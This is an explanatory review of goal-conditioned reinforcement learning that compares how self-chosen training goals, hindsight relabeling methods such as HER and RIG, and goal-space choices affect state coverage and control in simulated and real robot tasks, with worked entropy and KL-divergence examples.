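# How self-chosen training goals shape state coverage and control in goal-reaching agents

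## How an agent trains on goals it sets itself

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, called episodes, it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward. The standard setting has one reward function and therefore one task. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a goal as input, and a single policy has to learn to reach any goal in a large set.

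An engineer usually fixes an agent's training goals in advance. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) survey agents that instead generate their own goals and compute their own success signal. They call these agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Such an agent needs a goal sampler, a rule that picks the goal for the next episode. Even though nobody tells the agent to open a door, the sampler largely determines how much time it spends near one.

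When nobody supplies an agent's training goals, a rule called a goal sampler chooses them. The sampler may raise state coverage, meaning how widely and evenly the agent's visits spread over the states it could reach. It may also raise control, the agent's ability to reach whichever state someone commands. Either effect may occur only during training, because a user who deploys the finished policy normally supplies the goals and no longer needs the sampler.

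### One policy for many goals

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) simulates a robot arm that must push a box to a target position on a table. The state includes the angles and velocities of the arm's joints and the position, rotation and velocity of the box. The goal is only the position where the box should end up. A goal-conditioned policy, written π(s, g), takes the state s and the goal g and returns a small movement of the gripper. If the target moves from the left edge of the table to the right edge, the same network, given the same state, should push the box the other way.

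Most of these agents also learn a value function, Q(s, a, g), which predicts the total future reward if the arm takes action a in state s and then follows its policy towards g. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. In the pushing task, the reward is −1 for each step the box is off target and 0 for each step it is within a small tolerance of the target. Ignoring the discount, a value of −7 means about seven more steps off target. The agent learns to prefer actions with higher values.

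The idea predates deep learning by two decades. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced DG-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the expected number of steps from each situation to each goal, for every possible first action. After a move, the algorithm revises the entry for the current goal towards one step plus the lowest estimate from the new situation. It can make the same revision for every other goal, because the outcome of the move doesn't depend on which goal the agent was pursuing. Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* reports that, with this all-goals updating, the method needed an order of magnitude less data than ordinary Q-learning when the goal kept changing. However, the table grows with the square of the number of situations.

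In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with one function approximator, typically a neural network, that takes both a state and a goal as input and can estimate values for goals it has never trained on. In one test they trained it only on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and the resulting policy could still reach goals in the fourth. They deliberately left aside "the thorny issue of where goals come from", which goal samplers are meant to settle.

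### Why failed attempts remain useful

A reward that changes only on success is called sparse. Designers like sparse rewards because it is easy to check whether the box is on the target, and often hard to write a formula for partial progress that does not mislead. In a maze, for instance, rewarding the agent for getting closer to the exit in a straight line may lead it into a dead end. But an untrained arm receives −1 at every step of nearly every episode, and the learning algorithm cannot tell better actions from worse ones when the rewards are all the same. Random actions are likely to reach only nearby goals. If a task took ten correct moves in a row and a random move were correct one time in four, random behaviour would succeed about once in a million attempts.

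Most of the methods therefore store past steps in a replay buffer and keep learning from them with an off-policy algorithm. Such an algorithm can improve the current policy using experience that a different policy collected, such as the one the same arm used last week. An on-policy algorithm needs fresh experience from the policy it is improving.

With a buffer and an off-policy algorithm, an agent can learn from a failed attempt. Suppose the arm tries to push the box to the right and knocks it ten centimetres to the left. The goal influenced what the arm did but not the physics, so the record of how the box moved is still accurate, and it is a good demonstration of pushing left. In hindsight relabeling, the learner replaces the stored goal with the position the box reached, recomputes the reward, and learns from the attempt as a success. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned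 Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, compare this to walking to the supermarket and passing the dentist on the way, which teaches the walker a route to both. The usual version, hindsight experience replay (HER), relabels with goals that the agent achieved later in the same episode.

Few methods after Kaelbling's kept updating every goal from every step, because naive relabeling takes more computation with each goal added. Matthews and colleagues have revived the practice with a network that outputs values for all goals at once. With 512 goals, it ran 34 percent slower than learning about one goal per step, while relabeling each step with all 512 was more than 250 times slower still.

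### The training loop and its three choices

*Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes a wide range of goal-setting agents as one loop with three replaceable functions called SELECT, REWARD and RELABEL. SELECT samples the goals.

Before the arm moves, SELECT returns a goal, such as a spot thirty centimetres to the right of the box. The goal stays fixed for the whole episode, which lasts fifty steps in the robot-arm tasks. The policy chooses the actions, with some random noise added so that the arm occasionally tries something new. After each step, REWARD compares the outcome with the goal and returns −1 or 0, and the loop stores the step, the goal and the reward in the replay buffer. To learn, the algorithm draws a random batch of stored steps, 2,000 in the experiments. RELABEL replaces the goals on some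 of them and recomputes the rewards, and the algorithm then updates the value function and the policy.

The next episode starts with a slightly different policy and often a different SELECT, since many samplers depend on the buffer's contents or the policy's recent success rate. This feedback distinguishes a self-set curriculum from a fixed list of exercises. If a sampler sends the arm to the far side of the table, the buffer fills with experience from there, which changes the goals sampled next.

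HER changes only RELABEL, and its SELECT step still uses the goals that the environment provides. RIG (Nair et al., 2018) fits a generative model to the images the robot has seen and samples goals from that model. Skew-Fit does much the same but gives rare states extra weight. RIG and Skew-Fit have the same REWARD and RELABEL in Pitis and colleagues' table of methods, so a difference in their results can fairly count as evidence about the goal sampler.

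Other comparisons are harder to interpret. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed GoalGAN, which generates goals that the current policy reaches some of the time. MEGA, the method of Pitis and colleagues, practises rarely visited goals, but it also relabels heavily and learns off-policy, whereas GoalGAN does no relabeling and learns on-policy. If MEGA needs less experience than GoalGAN did, its choice of goals may explain only part of the difference. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and for their main comparison they reimplemented the competing selection rules in their own learning code.

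Newer methods fit the same loop. For example, the SELECT step in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) trains a separate policy to seek out hard goals, then picks at random among those whose difficulty falls between two bounds.

### Four distributions of goals

The phrase "the agent's goals" can refer to four different distributions, because the loop attaches goals to experience at more than one point.

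| Distribution | In the pushing task | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice goals | Positions the arm tries to push the box to | SELECT, directly |
| Achieved goals | Positions the box actually passes through, sought or not | SELECT, by way of what the policy manages to do |
| Training goals | Positions attached to stored steps when the policy is updated | RELABEL, working on what the buffer holds |
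| Test goals | Positions a user will ask for | The user |

REWARD has no line of its own. It changes what the policy learns to do, which changes the achieved goals some episodes later. Names for the goals vary between papers. Pitis and colleagues call practice goals "behavioural" and test goals "desired", while *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) calls the goal sampled before an episode the "original goal".

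Practice goals and achieved goals differ whenever the agent fails. If an arm always aims for the far edge but only gets the box to the middle, its practice goals are at the edge and its achieved goals are in the middle. Training goals can differ from both. In the relabeling mix that Pitis and colleagues settled on for a maze task, about 10 percent of the steps in a batch keep their stored goal. Roughly 40 percent get a goal achieved later in the same episode, 30 percent a test goal, 10 percent another goal achieved in the past, and 10 percent an old practice goal.

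A method's effect depends on which distribution it changes. Pitis and colleagues tested a technique that replays unusual episodes more often, which spreads out the training goals but leaves the practice goals unchanged. Adding it to a HER agent brought some success on a hard lifting task but, as expected, did not help in a maze where the test goals lay far from the start, because reweighting the buffer cannot add places the agent has never reached.

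Training goals also affect a policy independently of the goals it pursues in practice. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, isolated this effect by training policies on a fixed set of recorded experience, with no practice goals, and varying how far in the future the relabeled goals lay. At test time, a perfect planner gave every policy subgoals at the same short distance. Policies trained by imitating the recorded actions became much worse at reaching these subgoals as their training goals grew more distant. Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less. In both groups, the chosen action came to depend less on the goal and more on the current state.

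Some training mixes that included distant goals kept strong performance, so distance alone does not explain the effect. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to how little a distant goal reveals about which move to make now, since many different first moves can lead to the same goal. Relabeling can therefore affect the finished policy regardless of what the sampler does.

### Measuring spread, mismatch and control

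A small invented example lets us compare samplers by arithmetic. Suppose the table is divided into five regions of equal size, numbered outwards from where the box starts. The buffer records where the box has been, and we know the current policy's success rate for goals in each region.

| Region | Share of past visits | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 98% |
| 2 | 25% | 85% |
| 3 | 10% | 40% |
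| 4 | 4% | 12% |
| 5 | 1% | 2% |

Average success, the mean probability of reaching a goal over all test goals, depends on where the test goals lie. This policy succeeds 47.4 percent of the time when the goals are spread evenly over the five regions, and 84.6 percent of the time when they fall where the box has already been, in the proportions given in the middle column. An agent that practises mostly familiar goals can therefore look competent during training and still fail on more than half of evenly spread test goals.

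Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. For shares p₁ to p₅ it is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The five regions contribute 0.306, 0.347, 0.230, 0.129 and 0.046, for a total of 1.06 nats. Equal visits to all five would give ln 5, or 1.61 nats, the highest value possible. Since e^1.06 is about 2.9, the past visits are about as spread out as equal visits to three regions and none to the other two.

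The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution covers another. For a target distribution p and an actual distribution q, it is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the two match. Here p is an even spread of test goals over the five regions, and q is the distribution of past visits. Region 5 contributes 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.01), or 0.60 nats, to a total of 0.80. Swapping p and q changes the total to 0.55. If the box had never entered region 5, the divergence would be infinite in the original order but finite with p and q swapped.

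Pitis and colleagues start with the first version as their objective, using test goals as the target distribution and achieved goals as the actual one. In a long maze, this objective is infinite at first because the agent has never been near the test goals, so it can't be used to judge which practice goals would help. They therefore raise the entropy of the achieved goals first, then turn to the test goals once the two distributions overlap.

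Entropy and KL divergence both describe where the agent goes. Neither records whether it went there on command, and for that the usual measure is mutual information, the amount that knowing the commanded goal G tells about the state reached S. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2020), in *Skew-Fit*, write it in two equivalent ways:

I(S; G) = H(S) − H(S | G) = H(G) − H(G | S)

Here H(S | G) is the entropy that remains in the final state once the goal is known, and H(G | S) is the entropy that remains in the goal once the final state is known. Suppose a user commands "left half" and "right half" equally often. An arm that always complies visits each half equally often, so H(S) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. No uncertainty about the final half remains once the command is known, so the mutual information is also 0.69 nats. If the arm complies nine times in ten for each command, the remaining uncertainty is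 0.33 nats and the mutual information falls to 0.37. An arm that ignores the command and pushes either way at random has zero mutual information, even though it covers the table as well as the other two.

The right-hand form of the equation suggests that an agent can train by setting itself diverse goals, which raises H(G), and learning to reach them, which lowers H(G | S). Diverse goals alone don't guarantee that the agent will visit diverse states. Pong and colleagues point out that a policy could ignore its goals and stay in a single state, and their analysis of the sampler has to assume that this doesn't happen. Empowerment, a related quantity, is the largest mutual information that any choice of commands could produce.

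## Deciding what counts as a goal and when it is reached

Researchers have to decide what the goals are before they can compute entropy, KL divergence or mutual information. That choice determines what the agent's coverage refers to, even when it seems obvious, as with a box on a table.

The choice has three parts. Florensa and colleagues write the set of states that satisfy a goal g as

S^g = { s : d(f(s), g) ≤ ε }

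The function f picks out the part of the state that matters, d measures the distance between two points in the goal space, and ε is the tolerance. The main test subject is the ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. Its state has 41 dimensions, including joint angles and velocities, but f keeps only the two horizontal coordinates of the robot's centre of mass. The ant reaches a goal when its centre of mass comes within half a metre of the target.

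### Coverage counts only what the goal includes

An ant trained this way could cover a ten-metre square perfectly while staying in the same crouch. If it visits one spot twice, once standing and once on its back, both visits achieve the same goal. A sampler that favours rare goals, however strongly, gives the ant no reason to vary its posture in this goal space. If the designer added torso height as a third coordinate, standing tall in a far corner would become a separate goal, and possibly a rare one.

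Adding coordinates to a goal can make most combinations of values impossible to reach. Florensa and colleagues illustrate this with a point that can move only within a narrow strip. In two dimensions, the strip fills 20 percent of the goal space. Each further dimension ranges over ten units, of which the point can use 0.6, so the feasible share falls to 1.2 percent in three dimensions and 0.07 percent in four. Goals expressed in words have the same problem. *MAGELLAN* (2025), which trains language-model agents that choose their own goals, began with 19.5 million generated goals, 92 percent of them impossible. An agent choosing uniformly from the reduced set used in its experiments would still pick an impossible goal 80 percent of the time.

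A broad goal space can also include variation that the agent does not cause. The standard example is a television showing random static within the robot's view. Every frame is new, so a sampler that favours rare images would keep choosing static, and no action would reproduce the chosen frame. Pitis and colleagues avoid this by defining goals with a few hand-picked coordinates, such as the position of a block. They suspect that the designer's good choice of goal space is a major reason for their method's success.

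A larger tolerance makes accidental successes more common and requires less precise control. A disc with a radius of half a metre covers about 0.8 percent of the ant's square, and doubling the radius raises that to 3.1 percent. The designer must also choose when the goal has to be satisfied. In the mazes that Pitis and colleagues use, touching the goal once is enough, but in their lifting and stacking tasks the agent must still satisfy the goal when the episode ends. An arm that throws a box through the target would succeed under the first rule but not the second. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) notes that two ways of encoding the same task as a goal can lead to slightly different learning.

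### An even spread depends on the coordinates

The five-region example assumed regions of equal size, but size depends on how we measure it. For a continuous goal with density p(x), the counterpart of entropy is differential entropy, h = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx. If a box is equally likely to be anywhere along a one-metre table, its position has a differential entropy of ln 1, or 0 nats, in metres and ln 100, or 4.61 nats, in centimetres. This change of units doesn't affect comparisons between samplers, because every distribution gains the same 4.61 nats.

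An uneven stretch does more damage. Suppose a new coordinate leaves the left half of the table unchanged and stretches the right half threefold. The table is now two units long, with half a unit on the left and one and a half on the right.

| Distribution of the box | Left half / right half | Entropy in metres | Entropy in the stretched coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even in metres | 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.55 |
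| Even in the stretched coordinate | 25% / 75% | −0.13 | 0.69 |

(Differential entropy, unlike discrete entropy, can be negative.) Each distribution has the higher entropy in its own coordinate. An agent that maximised entropy in the stretched coordinate would send the box to the right half three times as often as to the left, even though the table had not changed. In general, changing the coordinate from x to y adds the average of ln |dy/dx| to the entropy, and that average depends on where the box tends to be. A camera at one end of the table stretches the coordinate this way, because a movement near the camera shifts more pixels than the same movement farther away.

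Pitis and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, though they did not run into it in their own tasks. They write that either the goal space has to be reasonably well behaved or someone has to reformulate the objective. The KL divergence from the test goals to the achieved goals does not depend on the coordinates, because the stretch factor appears in both densities and cancels in their ratio. A user who can specify the test goals can therefore measure the mismatch in any coordinates, but for an agent told only to spread out evenly, what counts as even depends on the coordinates someone chose.

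### Learning the goal space from images

If a robot has only a camera, no one has supplied f or d. The simplest option, treating whole images as goals and comparing them pixel by pixel, works badly because the reward gives little guidance. Once a puck no longer overlaps its target, the pixel error is about the same whether the puck is two centimetres away or twenty. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) proposed reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), which learns the goal space instead.

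RIG compresses each image with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an image s into a Gaussian distribution q(z | s) over short lists of numbers, called latent codes. The decoder turns a code z back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

E[ln p(s | z)] − β · KL( q(z | s) ‖ N(0, I) )

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder when its distribution for an image differs from a standard Gaussian. This packs the codes together around the origin, so a random code from that area is likely to decode to a plausible image. A larger β puts more weight on packing and less on detail. Nair and colleagues used β = 5 and found that values between about 1 and 10 worked. A VAE with an adjustable β is called a beta-VAE.

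Training starts with a simple exploration policy, which collects images for the VAE: 100 for the easiest task and 10,000 for the others. The encoder's mean for an image then serves as its code. Because the codes never match the standard Gaussian exactly, RIG fits a new Gaussian to them, with a separate mean and variance for each dimension. This fitted prior is the goal sampler. At the start of an episode RIG draws a code z_g from it, and the policy, which sees only codes, tries to bring the camera's current code close to z_g. The reward after each step is the negative distance between the new code z′ and the goal:

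r = −‖z′ − z_g‖

This formula has no tolerance, and RIG never marks a goal as reached during training. Any movement towards z_g in the latent space counts as progress, so the method relies on the VAE to place similar situations close together.

The same prior supplies training goals. When RIG updates the value function, it samples half of the relabeled goals anew from the prior and chooses the other half by HER's rule. Because a goal is a code, RIG can recompute the reward without generating an image. As the policy improves, the camera records scenes that were missing from the first batch of images, and the encoder might give them arbitrary codes. RIG therefore fine-tunes the VAE at intervals on a mixture of old and new images.

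A user of the finished policy supplies a photograph of the desired outcome, which the encoder converts to a code. Goals can also come from other sources. In *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals*, Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues (2020) trained a second policy to turn instructions such as "move blue puck North" into latent goals for a RIG-style policy.

### What RIG achieved

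Nair and colleagues tested RIG on a simulated Sawyer robot arm with seven joints. The tasks were reaching a position, pushing one or two pucks, opening a door, and picking up a ball. They measured how far the arm and objects ended up from their goal positions, which the agent never saw. RIG beat every earlier method they tried and did almost as well as an "oracle" agent that received the true positions. With two pucks it beat the oracle, probably because the oracle's reward had local minima, where every small change makes things worse. A policy trained with two pucks in view also worked when the test scene had zero, one or two pucks.

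On a real Sawyer robot arm, RIG learned to reach after about 10,000 steps, or an hour of interaction, and to push a puck after about 25,000. Over 15 test pushes, the puck stopped an average of 4.5 cm from its goal (standard deviation 2.5 cm). With the HER baseline, it stopped an average of 14.9 cm away (standard deviation 5.4 cm).

The ten-centimetre gap is weak evidence about goal sampling, because the two agents also differed in how they represented the scene and scored progress. The HER baseline worked on raw images and used pixel error as its reward. In the simulated comparisons, the baselines even had an advantage in their practice goals, since Nair and colleagues let them practise on real goal images drawn from the test distribution.

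The ablations, which change one component at a time, are more informative. On the simulated pushing task, the agent learned faster when its reward was based on latent distance rather than pixel error. Latent distance also did much better than a variant that weighted each dimension by the encoder's precision, so that the reward tracked the log probability of the goal code. Nair and colleagues suspect that very small encoder variances made some of those rewards enormous. Relabeling with either goals from the prior or goals from later in the episode helped a great deal, and an equal mixture of the two did best by a wide margin. Across three simulated tasks, the mixture matched or beat the alternatives.

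A similar mixture also helped on standard robot-arm tasks with known positions and no images. When Nair and colleagues drew half of the relabeled goals uniformly from the goal space, the agent learned better than with HER's rule alone. Both experiments changed the training goals, and none of the ablations varied the practice goals alone. The paper therefore shows that RIG's learned space is useful, but not that its prior is a good way to choose what to practise.

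### Practice that follows habit

One reason to doubt this is that no part of RIG's objective rewards coverage. The VAE learns to reproduce the images it receives, and the prior describes where their latent codes lie. If the box has spent most of its time near the start, most imagined goals will also show it there.

In the five-region example, a prior that modelled the past perfectly would give this row:

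| Region | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past visits | 60% | 25% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Share of RIG's practice goals | 60% | 25% | 10% | 4% | 1% |

The practice goals are no more evenly spread than the visits, and most episodes go to goals the policy has nearly mastered. Region 5 would be the target in one episode out of 100, and the policy reaches it on 2 percent of attempts, so there would be one deliberate success in 5,000 episodes. If practice were spread evenly over the regions, there would be one in 250.

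Coverage can still grow, because random noise in the actions and failed attempts sometimes move the box somewhere new, and fine-tuning adds those images to the model. But new places are represented in proportion to how often the box reached them, and familiar places keep accumulating visits. Pitis and colleagues, who tested sampling from past achieved goals in a maze, call this a "rich get richer" problem. Pong and colleagues saw it in RIG's image tasks, where the imagined door was always closed unless they gave rare states extra weight.

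A real prior only approximates the distribution of past visits, and its errors need not help. Suppose the latent code were a single number equal to the region's number. The past visits would have a mean of 1.61 and a standard deviation of 0.89. A Gaussian with those values would put only about 0.06 percent of goals in region 5, compared with 1 percent of the visits in the data, because a bell curve has thin tails. It would also put about 11 percent of goals below 0.5, where there is no region. Actual latent spaces have more dimensions and less regular shapes, but the example shows how a smooth prior can undersample places the agent has been and generate goals in places that do not exist.

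### Imagined goals that the scene rules out

A realistic goal may still be unreachable in the current scene. If a robot has practised with a red puck and a blue one, RIG may generate a goal with the red puck in the far corner when only the blue one is on the table. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2019) points out that sampling from the prior assumes every state in the data is reachable at any time. The paper's solution, context-conditioned RIG, splits the latent code into two parts.

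A separate encoder turns the first image of the episode into a context code, and the decoder receives both this code and an ordinary latent code for the current image. The VAE's penalty applies only to the ordinary code, so training favours storing whatever stays fixed during an episode, such as the puck's colour, in the context code and only what changes, such as its position, in the ordinary code. To imagine a goal, the robot keeps the current episode's context code and samples a new ordinary code. Relabeling also keeps the context code, so a stored step with the blue puck is never given a goal for the red one.

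In a simulated pushing task where the puck took a random colour each episode, ordinary RIG never improved on its initial random policy, while the context-conditioned version approached the oracle. The context-conditioned version also came close to the oracle in a navigation task with 15 arrangements of walls, though it needed more experience. The improvement was much smaller on a real robot, which trained on 20 objects using about three hours of random interaction and a little further practice. The median distance between object and goal was 17.1 cm for RIG and 14.0 cm for the context-conditioned version, with ten trials each and standard deviations of 7 to 8 cm. The context-conditioned version's median was 11.5 cm on objects it had not trained with.

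The context also captures some variation that the robot cannot control. Lighting that differs between morning and evening is constant within an episode, so the method can treat it as context and leave it out of the imagined changes. Television static would still cause trouble because it changes from frame to frame, as the puck's position does, and the training objective does not distinguish changes the robot causes from changes it only observes.

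*Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2025) filters the goals instead. Its method, physics-informed RIG, uses separate latent variables for object motion and appearance, and trains the motion variables under constraints such as joint limits and conservation of momentum. At the start of an episode, it draws a batch of candidate goals from the prior, scores each for physical validity and for reachability from the current state, and picks one with probability proportional to the product of the two scores.

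A filter of this kind can reject a goal in which the puck floats in mid-air, but it does not correct the bias towards familiar places and may make it worse. Suppose, in the five-region example, that every candidate is physically valid and that the reachability score equals the policy's current success rate. Multiplying the two rows and rescaling raises region 1's share from 60 to 70 percent and cuts region 5's from 1 percent to about 0.02 percent. A score that estimated what the arm could reach after more training would do less harm, but it is harder to learn.

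The reported results are mixed. In the paper's table of final object distances, physics-informed RIG improves on RIG in all three simulated tasks: 0.129 against 0.144 for pushing, 0.120 against 0.218 for reaching, and 0.163 against 0.188 for pick-and-place. Skew-Fit does better at pushing, with 0.100, although the paper describes the physics-informed method as well ahead on that task's learning curves. The paper also reports that the physics-informed method has the lowest latent distance in every task, but the table contradicts this. Context-conditioned RIG does worse than plain RIG throughout. Physics-informed RIG also needs a designer to write physical constraints for each task, whereas learning goals from images was attractive partly because it avoided hand engineering.

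### Measuring goals by travel time

RIG's latent distance reflects how images look, but getting between two states that look alike can take many steps. For example, a robot separated from its goal by a thin wall may need a hundred steps to reach it, even if the goal is only centimetres away. Several recent methods therefore use temporal distance, the number of steps needed to get from one state to another.

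In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) describe a goal entirely by its temporal distances from all other states. On a table with three landmark positions, a goal might become the list (4, 9, 2), meaning four steps from the first landmark, nine from the second and two from the third. Stretching an axis does not change these counts, so the description does not depend on the original coordinates. They prove that the full list of distances from all states contains enough information for an optimal goal-reaching policy. They also prove that noise the agent cannot control does not affect the description, provided that each image reveals the underlying situation and success depends only on that situation. Under these conditions, two photographs with a box in the same place but different static on a television have identical descriptions.

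A large environment has too many states to store a distance from each one, so Park and colleagues train two networks, ψ for states and φ for goals, whose product ψ(s)ᵀφ(g) predicts a transformed temporal distance. They give φ(g) to the policy as the goal. This brings back some of the dependence on coordinates. Doubling one dimension of φ and halving the same dimension of ψ leaves every predicted distance unchanged but changes the straight-line distances between goal codes, which a RIG-style reward would use.

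Park and colleagues tested the idea on fixed sets of recorded experience. Across 13 tasks with known positions, one standard learning algorithm averaged 41 percent success with the learned goals and 34 percent with the original ones. In seven image-based tasks, the learned goals were best or tied for best in five. The learned goals failed completely on two visual puzzles, where raw goal images gave success rates of 22 and 65 percent. This is probably because the network encodes the goal separately from the current image and so cannot compare the two pixel by pixel. When they imposed the same separation on raw images, success also fell to zero.

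Temporal distance can also replace the reward. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) trains a network to predict how many steps separate two states in an imagined trajectory, as a fraction of the trajectory's length, and uses the prediction to train the policy to reach its goal efficiently. Such an estimate depends on the routes in its training data, so it can be too high for a nearby goal if those routes are indirect.

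It is unclear how much a better description of the goal improves control. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned goal codes of Park and colleagues with exact temporal distances computed in simulated mazes. Six of nine comparisons showed no statistically distinguishable difference, and the other three did not all favour the exact distances. In a large ant maze, the success rate was 32.2 percent with learned codes, 30.0 percent with exact distances, and 31.9 percent with random numbers that identified the goal's cell but contained no information about distance.

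The description of the agent's own position mattered far more. Adding 256 wave-like functions of the ant's coordinates to its observation raised success from 32.2 to 83.9 percent. Standardising the coordinates alone, a routine rescaling, cut success to 7.1 percent. A change of units can therefore affect what a network learns even when it does not change how distributions rank by entropy. The learned goal codes still added about 13 percentage points when the position features were included. The position features did not help in manipulation tasks or simpler mazes.

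All of these tests used recorded data, so they examined how a policy uses its goal but not how an agent should choose one. A random code can be enough for a policy, which only has to distinguish between goals. A sampler that estimates which areas are rare also needs information about which goals are near each other, and random codes do not contain it.

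## Choosing which goals to relabel past experience with

Once the goal space is fixed, the next choice is which of its goals to attach to stored steps. HER leaves the practice goals to the environment, so its results show how far an agent can get when only its training goals change.

### The HER algorithm

After each episode of the training loop, the algorithm of Andrychowicz and colleagues performs three operations:

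1. It stores each step as (s, a, r, s′, g), where s′ is the next state and r is the reward for the environment's goal g.
2. A relabeling strategy picks extra goals for each step. For each extra goal g′, the algorithm computes the reward r′ that the step would have earned and stores another copy, (s, a, r′, s′, g′).
3. It updates the value function and the policy on random batches that mix original and relabeled copies.

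The simplest version uses only one extra goal, the one that the episode's last state satisfies. The function f from the previous section maps that state to this goal.

The update rule explains why relabeling is legitimate. For a learner with a fixed list of actions, such as a deep Q-network (DQN), each update moves Q(s, a, g′) towards

r(s, a, g′) + γ max Q(s′, a′, g′)

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′. The learner can compute the reward for any goal, and the second term is its own estimate. Only s′ comes from the world, and given s and a it does not depend on the goal.

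Relabeling is harder for an on-policy learner because it must estimate how well the current policy does when pursuing g′, using actions taken while pursuing g. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) extends relabeling to this setting by reweighting the stored actions according to how likely the policy would be to take them under the new goal. On a small test problem, one version found excellent policies more than 400 batches sooner than the same kind of learner without hindsight, though its policies got worse with further training.

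### Flipping bits

That test problem is a variant of one that Andrychowicz and colleagues use to motivate HER. The state is a row of n bits, and action i flips bit i. Each episode lasts n steps, with a random starting row and a random goal row. The reward is −1 until the two rows match. Plain DQN solves the problem for up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible rows. With HER, DQN easily solves it for 50 bits, or about 10¹⁵ rows.

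Andrychowicz and colleagues remark that a lack of diversity in the visited states is not the real problem in this bit-flipping task, and we can check this. The starting row is uniformly random and random flips keep it that way, so an untrained agent's visits already have the highest possible entropy, and no goal sampler could raise it. That entropy is n ln 2 for n bits, or 27.7 nats for 40 bits. Yet a 40-step episode visits at most 41 of about 1.1 trillion rows, so the chance of hitting the target is at most about one in 27 billion.

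An agent can spread its visits perfectly evenly across states and still have almost no control over which one it reaches. Relabeling supplies the control without changing the spread. In a bit-flipping task, the network can learn from the rows of bits it happens to reach that flipping a mismatched bit helps, and it can apply this to targets it has never seen. This generalisation is unusually easy in bit-flipping because the same rule works everywhere. Learning to push a box around the near half of a table helps less with pushing it around the far half.

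### The robot-arm experiments

The main experiments include two tasks besides box-pushing. In the sliding task, the arm hits a puck so that the puck stops at a target beyond the arm's reach. In the pick-and-place task, the arm lifts a box to a target in the air. The learner is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared DDPG alone, with HER, and with an exploration bonus proportional to 1/√N for a state visited N times.

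DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks, and adding the bonus brought some progress only on sliding. With HER, the agent solved all three almost perfectly. The bonus rewards novelty directly, so its failure suggests that coverage was not the main obstacle in these tasks either. Exploration was easier in pick-and-place, however, because half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials at first, and in 5 of 5 after retraining with noise added to its observations.

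The comparison may overstate how much these tasks need relabeling. *Maximum Entropy-Regularized Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sun and Tresp, 2019) reports that on a later release of similar tasks, DDPG without HER reached 99.9 percent success at pushing, 75.7 percent at sliding and 39.3 percent at pick-and-place. Training used 19 processors instead of the earlier 8, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

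HER also helped when every episode had the same practice goal. The training goals still varied because the box ended up in different places. Learning was slower than with many practice goals, so Andrychowicz and colleagues advise training on many goals even if the user cares about only one. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), where the paper was published, objected that the single-goal and many-goal success rates refer to different goals, and that the single goal might just be a hard one. Another reviewer suspected that HER's power in these demonstrations came more from identifying good subgoals than from how the algorithm uses them. Andrychowicz and colleagues did define goals by the object's position alone, so the learner did not have to work out what matters.

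### Four relabeling strategies

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways of picking the extra goals. The learner stores k relabeled copies of each original step.

| Strategy | Where the extra goals come from |
|---|---|
| Final | The last state of the same episode |
| Future | k random later states in the same episode |
| Episode | k random states in the same episode, earlier or later |
| Random | k random states from all of training so far |

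Every strategy except "random" solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, whatever the value of k. "Future" with k of 4 or 8 did best overall, and it was the only strategy that nearly solved sliding. At k = 4, relabeled goals make up 80 percent of the training goals. Performance dropped for k above 8, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute to the small share of original goals left in the buffer.

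The broadest strategy therefore did worst, probably because the reward is sparse. When the new goal is a later state from the same episode, the recorded actions did lead there. If T steps remain in the episode, including the current one, the next state is chosen as the goal with probability 1/T. Averaged over a 50-step episode, at least 9 percent of the relabeled steps receive the success reward immediately, and the value function can pass that success back to earlier steps.

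Goals drawn from outside a trajectory rarely match what happened in it. For the simulated ant, the tolerance disc around a goal covers 0.8 percent of the square, so evenly spread goals would match the outcome of a step less than 1 percent of the time. All other steps would get a reward of −1, whether the action was good or bad.

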